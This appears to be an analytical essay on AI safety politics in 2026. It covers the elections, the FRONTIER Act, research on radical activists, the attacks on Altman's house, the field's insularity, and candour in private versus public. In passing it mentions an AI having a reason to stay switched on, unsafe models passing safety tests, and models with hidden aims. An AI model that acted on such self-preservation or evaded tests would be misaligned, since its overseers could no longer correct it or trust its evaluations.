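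The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Among those who opposed data centres in the August survey, 48 percent intended to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25 percent for a Republican, and opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. That is a correlation, and people who disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he praised them. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising also tended to do worse than those who didn't. The magazine Reason suggests that Republicans had by then turned against data centres too, which left less to distinguish the candidates. It also acknowledges that it would be silly to credit such a lopsided result to a single issue.

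The local ballot measures are the one case in which the public clearly caused the outcome. Mills reports that the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 contests on 3 November. Voters approved 27 measures against development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little partisan difference in how the areas that restricted data centres had voted. These votes changed what companies can build in some places, but they don't require anyone to test an AI model.

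### What Congress took up first

Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the cost of supplying data centres with electricity. This fits Leicht's prediction that politicians would satisfy voters' demand for AI regulation with measures unrelated to catastrophe. However, a senator had already introduced the bill in September, and the vote only began the amendment process.

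Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and requires them to report incidents and submit to independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one that a company was using only internally. Leicht had expected safety advocates to lose that kind of provision in a trade-off.

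The original version of the bill would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and transparency about risk. On 19 November, after her party had won its majorities, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. The bill became stronger while the public was paying attention, but the immediate cause was that Democrats would soon control the House, and voters had many reasons for electing them. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes, so the stronger bill may have lost some of the Republican support it needs.

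That support matters because the Democrats hold 56 seats in the Senate, four short of what they need to overcome a filibuster and 11 short of what they need to override a veto. Democrats also have their own reasons to delay, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it would take work away from their committees. More than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety, but a caucus can't pass legislation by itself.

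So far, public attention has led to quick decisions where voters could decide directly, and to many proposals elsewhere. Nobody knows yet whether Congress will pass a good law, a bad one or none.

### Whether radicals help moderates

Public attention also brings in people whom moderates can't control. Rogers, the Social Change Lab researcher, told Transformer that radicals can help a movement by drawing attention to its issue, or harm it, particularly if they turn violent. Her example of radicals helping is Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the roadblocks and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with making insulation a prominent issue, after which more moderate groups won real policy changes. But energy prices in Britain soared soon after the protests, which alone would have made insulation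 more popular.

Experiments can rule out that sort of coincidence. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two in *PNAS Nexus* in 2022, one about the animal rights movement and one about the climate movement, with 2,772 participants in all. Participants read about a moderate group, which the researchers always described in the same way, and a second group that was either radical or moderate. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, apparently because the contrast made the moderates seem less extreme. Radical demands didn't account for the effect.

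The effect outside an experiment may be small. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, including Rogers, surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth. This suggests the protest contributed, but other news that month could also have changed their views.

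These findings give little support to the hope that a call to ban superintelligence will make the FRONTIER Act look mild, because tactics, rather than demands, produced the contrast. PauseAI forbids its members from doing anything illegal, so it gives up any benefit radical tactics might bring. The experiments also measured support for a moderate group, not for a law. Participants could see that the two groups were separate, but Leicht doubts that voters would.

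### The attack on Altman's house

The Molotov cocktail attack of April 2026 is the case people most often have in mind when they worry about radicals. Within days, two other people, aged 23 and 25, shot at Altman's door. Nobody was hurt in either attack. Sun (2026) writes in *AI populism's warning shots* that the twenty-year-old accused of the first attack had joined a PauseAI chat group on Discord. He had also published an essay on existential risk that called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" who were gambling with the lives of people's children. Less was known about the other two.

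Those writings show that he feared extinction and despised the executives. They don't show which of these moved him, or whether something else in his life mattered more, and Sun says she doesn't know what motivated any of the attackers. In September, Coxon used almost the same language about gambling to an audience of millions, and his response was to resign.

Most people in AI safety condemned the attack, including some of Altman's harshest critics. Sun saw a different reaction on Instagram and fears that many disillusioned young people will come to see AI executives as justified targets. Instagram comments come from people who feel strongly enough to write them, so they can't show how common that view is.

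Other violence that month had no evident connection with extinction. Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indiana who had recently approved a data center in his district, woke to 13 gunshots and found a note on his doorstep that read "NO DATA CENTERS". If campaigners stopped mentioning extinction and talked only about local harms, they would still be raising an issue that had led to a shooting.

Sun argues that people who warn about AI aren't to blame for the attacks but should expect violence as a consequence of their warnings, especially if their language is inflammatory. She may be right, but one case can't show it. Suppose ten million people hear the warnings in a year and one of them attacks somebody. To tell whether the warnings made an attack more likely, a researcher would need to know how often similar people who hadn't heard them attack somebody. Attacks are so rare that the warnings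 could double the danger and nobody could tell from a year's figures. For the same reason, a year without attacks wouldn't prove the warnings harmless. If a court established that the man acted because he expected AI to kill everyone, that would show that this fear can contribute to one person's decision to attack, but not whether the warnings make violence more common overall.

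## What insiders gain and lose by talking among themselves

Insiders who discuss extinction only with each other are unlikely to provoke a stranger to violence. A more ordinary advantage is that they can skip background explanations. Two alignment researchers can say "instrumental convergence" and go straight to arguing about whether training could prevent it. With a newcomer, they would first have to explain why an AI with almost any job has a reason to stay switched on. If the argument depends on ten ideas like this, the newcomer may spend the whole conversation learning them and never hear the argument.

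Mistakes also do little harm when the audience is small and patient. A researcher can suggest a safety test over lunch, hear from a colleague how an unsafe model could pass it, and drop the idea right away. If she had recommended the same test to a Senate committee, opponents could quote it against her for years, and she would have a reason to keep defending it.

A small field can change direction easily. In an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, Hubinger defended MIRI's earlier, highly theoretical research on the grounds that nobody then had a capable general-purpose model to experiment on. By 2024 he thought the best research was all empirical. A popular movement that had spent ten years demanding money for theory would have found it harder to change its position.

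The online forum LessWrong protects this kind of conversation by filtering newcomers. Moderators check new users' first contributions. In 2023, after ChatGPT brought in many people who wanted to discuss AI, the forum published a guide warning that it would hold new users' writing about AI to a particularly high standard. It might reject a contribution that added little if the author had apparently not tried to understand the site's culture. Anyone can still read the forum, so it is much more open than a private meeting.

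The quality standard is easy to defend, since a few moderators can't give every newcomer a long reply. Judging people by their grasp of the culture is riskier. A factory manager might spot a mistake in an argument about how quickly an AI could build robots, but describe it in terms insiders don't use. A moderator who has read hundreds of weak posts by newcomers could easily mistake her post for another one.

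Some insiders may also prefer each other's company. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, told the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* that she suspected the field's insularity was deliberate. She remembered people complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were joining and that AI safety was less fun than it used to be. Her organisation recruits the public, so she has a side in this dispute.

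### Nguyen's argument about experts and the public

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a more exact version of the worry behind Leicht's "lowest common denominator" in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022). He considers what happens when experts have to justify their work to people who can't judge it:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts have no access to many of the experts' real reasons.
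3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts what the experts say and do.

The second premise isn't meant as an insult, since nobody can master more than a small part of human knowledge. A nuclear scientist is a layperson about medicine and carpentry. Nguyen argues that even a public made up entirely of experts would reach "a lowest common denominator of understanding" when judging a specialised subject together, because most of them would know little about it. Experts also can't always put their reasons into words. A skilled paediatrician may see that a baby is ill before she can explain how she knows.

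The distortion is mild if experts act as before and just invent a reason for the paperwork, a problem the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned about in her 2002 lectures on trust. It is more severe if overseers can check the records, because experts may then have to avoid anything they can't defend in public. In the worst case, experts themselves can come to prefer the publicly acceptable reasons.

Nguyen illustrates this with the National Endowment for the Arts, an American public funder that Congress criticised for supporting plays with poor ticket sales. The Endowment could respond by choosing the best plays from those likely to sell reasonably well. Or it could choose whichever plays would sell the most tickets, and then its knowledge of theatre would hardly matter.

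Another of his examples is the US State Department's ratings of countries' efforts against sex trafficking, which count arrests and convictions. Poverty drives much of the trafficking, so a country that reduces poverty may have fewer traffickers to convict and get a worse rating. Similarly, if a government judged alignment research by the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, researchers would have a reason to work on refusals and neglect hidden aims, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

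Nguyen also discusses "intimate reasons", which only people with a certain shared experience can fully appreciate. His university set up a support programme for LGBTQ+ students, and its staff wanted to create spaces only for those students. Administrators minimally understood the staff's reasons, but they had not lived with the kind of harassment that motivated the request, and they gave more weight to the worry that excluding others would be discriminatory. If the staff could propose only what the administrators fully understood, there would be little point in hiring people with that experience.

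This argument fits AI insiders less well. Someone who has watched several generations of models improve may feel the danger more strongly than someone who has read about it. But the case for extinction risk is mostly an argument about what future systems might do, and its supporters should be able to state it. A group whose members had talked each other into a mistake would also say that outsiders would understand if they had been there.

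Nguyen accepts the obvious reply to both arguments, that experts who answer to nobody can be wrong, lazy or corrupt. An outsider often can't tell whether a funder gave a grant to an unknown artist because of her promise or because of an old friendship. He thinks societies have to trade some expertise for some protection, and that close public scrutiny is most justified when mistakes would do great harm and there is good reason to suspect bias. Scrutiny is also easier to justify when the experts lack some of the relevant knowledge. For example, machine-learning experts who develop an algorithm to predict reoffending have to choose between different ideas of fairness, which is outside their expertise.

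Decisions about extinction from AI meet all these conditions. A mistake could kill everyone, the companies profit from going ahead, and an engineer can know how to train a model without knowing how much risk other people should bear. Nguyen's argument therefore supports letting researchers answer mainly to other researchers about which experiment to run next, but it does little to justify companies hiding the risks they take. Even oversight by other experts has a drawback, as Nguyen points out, because the public then has to trust the overseers, who may hope for jobs in the industry they regulate.

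His argument also concerns having to win the public's approval, which is different from explaining something to the public. A researcher can describe the danger on the radio without letting the listeners choose her experiments.

### What 17 specialists thought the field had got wrong

*Big Picture AI Safety* asked 17 specialists whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. The table shows how many raised each main complaint.

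| Complaint | Specialists who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on abstract arguments | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| The founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad | 5 |
| Too little independent thinking | 4 |
| Calling for a pause | 3 |
| Underestimating the public and policy | 3 |

The specialists chose which mistakes to mention, so the nine who didn't bring up insularity may have agreed with the eight who did. The sample was small and informal, so the specialists' reasons are more useful than the counts.

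Two people thought those in AI safety had been too quick to dismiss researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination. One of them, Adam Gleave, argued that the two groups often want the same thing. For example, both want independent audits, and stopping a chatbot from producing toxic text is a good test of whether developers can align it. Two others wanted more contact with universities, partly so that more safety research would get peer review.

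Insularity may also have affected how the field understands its central problem. Gillian Hadfield told the interviewer that safety researchers get values wrong because they don't consult social scientists. Many assume there is a set of "human values" that everyone would agree on, whereas social scientists think people create and change norms through their dealings with one another. If she is right, an engineer who tries to give an AI human values has misunderstood the task.

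Jargon was another complaint. "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, saves specialists only a few words. A newcomer who hears "HPMOR", the abbreviated title of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, mostly learns that the others have read something she hasn't. Two specialists thought such terms put people off and made the community seem like a cult. Sherman told Transformer he would rather have "regular people" explain AI risk in their own communities than "strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language".

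Secrecy also harms the research. Ajeya Cotra thought some groups, including MIRI, had been too reluctant to publish because they feared their results would help companies build more capable AI. That fear may sometimes be a good reason not to publish, but it leaves few people able to find mistakes in the work.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, explained why outsiders might suspect the field's motives. The field raises a lot of money, seeks influence in companies and governments, keeps information secret, and favours people who share its worries when it gives out jobs and grants. Each of these may have a good explanation, but a group that wanted power would do the same things. He said an outside observer finds it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations". He recommended that the field be more open and explain the risks in a way the public could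 follow.

Daniel Filan said an outsider would also be suspicious because concern about safety contributed to the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which then competed to build the technology. If people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, he said, "you might think that something was going wrong". Jamie Bernardi said one benefit was that ChatGPT had brought AI to the attention of the public and politicians.

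People who know little about a group's aims can easily suspect it of opposite things. Much of the early money and talent in AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said people in Silicon Valley place effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, a senator known for wanting to rein in big companies, while people on the left in Washington think they are "the devil". Most other people ask, "Who are you guys?", according to Singh, who trains video-makers.

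Transformer argues that insiders' silence created a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicals are now filling. The lobbyists would surely have turned up anyway. But someone who first hears about superintelligence from a lobbyist will probably also hear the lobbyist's account of the people who fear it. If she has never heard from those people, she can't compare that account with what they say themselves.

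### "Democratising Risk" and the replies to it

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp argued that the basic terms of existential risk research had its founders' values built into them. They called the dominant view the "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that technology will let people exceed human limits with the beliefs that the best future contains the most total happiness and that the far future matters overwhelmingly.

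Cremer and Kemp's main example was Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the most advanced technology that is feasible. If people lived sustainably and as equals for the next billion years but never made another major technological advance, that would be an existential catastrophe under this definition, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would put the two in the same category. They also noted that journalists had repeatedly reported the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

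One cost of shorthand is that insiders who say "existential risk" to each other every day may forget that the term includes a judgement about which futures are worth having. A layperson who hears it will probably think of everyone dying. Cremer and Kemp recommended studying the likelihood of extinction separately from what makes a future good.

Cremer and Kemp also called the field elitist. Most of it was in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money came from a few technology billionaires, yet its ideas had already appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General. Singh, who grew up in India, made a similar complaint to Transformer, asking how people unlike him could design a solution that benefits him when they don't know how he feels. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that an unrepresentative view can be correct, but they objected to a small group having so much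 influence over which risks everybody takes.

They criticised the field for recommending research into safe AI over delaying or stopping AI development, a complaint that is now out of date. The assumption that research was the better option seemed fixed in 2021, but MIRI now wants a worldwide halt and many other insiders want at least a slowdown.

Cremer described the field's response to the paper in a 2021 post on effective altruism's main online forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She and Kemp had written 28 versions and shown the paper to more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half of them because they would probably disagree. Many reviewers were helpful, but some, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Cremer wrote that she didn't know whether this fear was justified. She also wrote that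 she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors, and that people who didn't dare to say the same things had thanked them privately.

Several people who controlled grants replied that they were not penalizing criticism. One said the paper wouldn't count against its authors or their institutions. Another said that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. A third offered to help find money for more criticism of this kind. These replies make it unlikely that the funders had a policy of punishing critics, but they do less to remove the fear. A junior researcher whose mentor thinks criticism is dangerous may keep quiet whatever the funders intend, and it is hard to count the papers that people decide not to write.

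Other replies were about the paper itself. One reader thought it covered too much, asserted more than it argued, and ignored obvious difficulties such as how a democracy could include future generations. Another objected to its suggestion that a future without industry might be acceptable, saying that nearly half of all children might die in such a future. A defender answered that people can want to stop a particular technology without opposing all progress, and pointed out that many places have banned government use of facial recognition. Some of the hostility Cremer met may therefore have been ordinary disagreement with a very ambitious paper. The post gives too little detail about the attempts to stop publication for an outsider to judge them.

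One commenter argued that funders had a responsibility to reduce the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them. Others objected strongly, saying that people should answer bad ideas rather than suppress them.

### A bubble or an echo chamber

In a 2020 paper, "Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles", Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with other views. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps only because their friends all read the same things. In an echo chamber, members may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Members must also accept certain core beliefs, which include reasons for that distrust. If a leader has warned that critics will call the group paranoid, hearing the accusation may make members trust the leader more.

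Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Contact with outsiders can burst a bubble, but an echo chamber may survive it because its members already have an explanation for what outsiders say. They would have to start trusting some outsiders before those outsiders' arguments could have much effect.

There is decent evidence that insiders are partly in a bubble. Their own specialists complain of too little contact with universities, social scientists and AI ethics researchers, and many of them live in the same few places. But they do hear from some well-informed opponents. LeCun's dismissals of existential risk are well known, and safety specialists spent months exchanging arguments with superforecasters who remained unconvinced.

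The evidence for an echo chamber is weaker. Four of the 17 specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought people in the field relied too much on a few leading thinkers, and Alex Turner complained of "hero worship". Cremer reported in her post that reviewers who identified more strongly with effective altruism tended to react worse to the paper. This was her impression rather than a measurement, and effective altruism only partly overlaps with AI safety.

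But the specialists also criticised their own leaders by name and disagreed about basic strategy. Turner said Bostrom had been completely wrong to think that training an AI with rewards necessarily makes it want to maximise reward. Some thought Yudkowsky and the protesters sounded too extreme, while David Krueger thought the field was too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. People in a complete echo chamber wouldn't normally tell an interviewer that its founding texts were mistaken. But all 17 interviewees accepted to some degree that AI is an existential risk, so the interviews can't show how insiders treat people who reject that belief.

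A better test would be how insiders respond to someone who knows the arguments well and still rejects them. If they answer her objections, they are behaving like a normal research community. If they mostly attribute her disagreement to her salary or her failure to understand, they are behaving more like an echo chamber, even though both explanations are sometimes true. Critics who assume that every warning about extinction is marketing would fail the same test.

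On the present evidence, "bubble" describes the insiders better, though some of them may distrust critics enough for the other word to fit.

### Saying one thing in private and another in public

People reasonably speak differently to different audiences. A cancer specialist may discuss a tumour's genetic markers with a colleague, then tell the patient that the cancer has spread and that he probably has a year or two to live. The patient hears less detail, but if he read the colleague's notes, he wouldn't feel that the specialist had misled him.

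Insiders can test a public statement by asking whether the audience would judge them differently after hearing what they say in private. A researcher who explains alignment to her neighbour without using the word passes this test. An executive who tells television viewers that his company has the danger under control, but tells his friends that he expects a catastrophe, fails it. Insiders can still choose which true concern to mention first, since that needn't mislead anyone.

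It is harder to judge whether to leave out a whole subject. Insiders have argued for about two decades over what goals a superintelligence should be given. A campaigner for an international halt may avoid this question because it is hard to explain and governments could agree to a halt without answering it. But a listener who notices her changing the subject may suspect that a few people in California intend to choose everyone's future. She could prevent much of this suspicion by saying that insiders disagree about the question and that a halt would give other people time to help answer it.

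Making every conversation public wouldn't solve the problem. O'Neill, in a passage quoted by Nguyen, warned that people who know everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". Insiders who expected outsiders to read every message might stop admitting doubts in writing, and colleagues would lose some of the candour that makes private discussion useful.

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. A few weeks later, one of its founders, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing it would help with recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI released the email in March 2024 while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk. The founders could have argued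 publicly for keeping dangerous research secret, which is a respectable position. Because they discussed it privately instead, the public learned years later that the company's openness was partly a way of attracting staff, and this gave people a reason to doubt its other principles.

Private conversations can damage trust even when nobody has lied. In November 2009 someone published more than a thousand stolen emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. One mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". The scientists used "trick" to mean a clever technique, and the decline was in some tree-ring data that had stopped matching thermometer readings. To many outsiders it sounded as if the scientists were hiding a fall in temperature. An inquiry the following year found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty, but criticised their lack of openness and said the graph the email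 referred to had been misleading. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the affair reduced Americans' trust in climate scientists, mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views.

If a safety group's emails showed that it had hidden its fear of extinction behind mild policy proposals, readers might believe in the danger and still stop trusting the group. The group would have more to lose than an AI company, because it has no product to sell and depends on people believing what it says.
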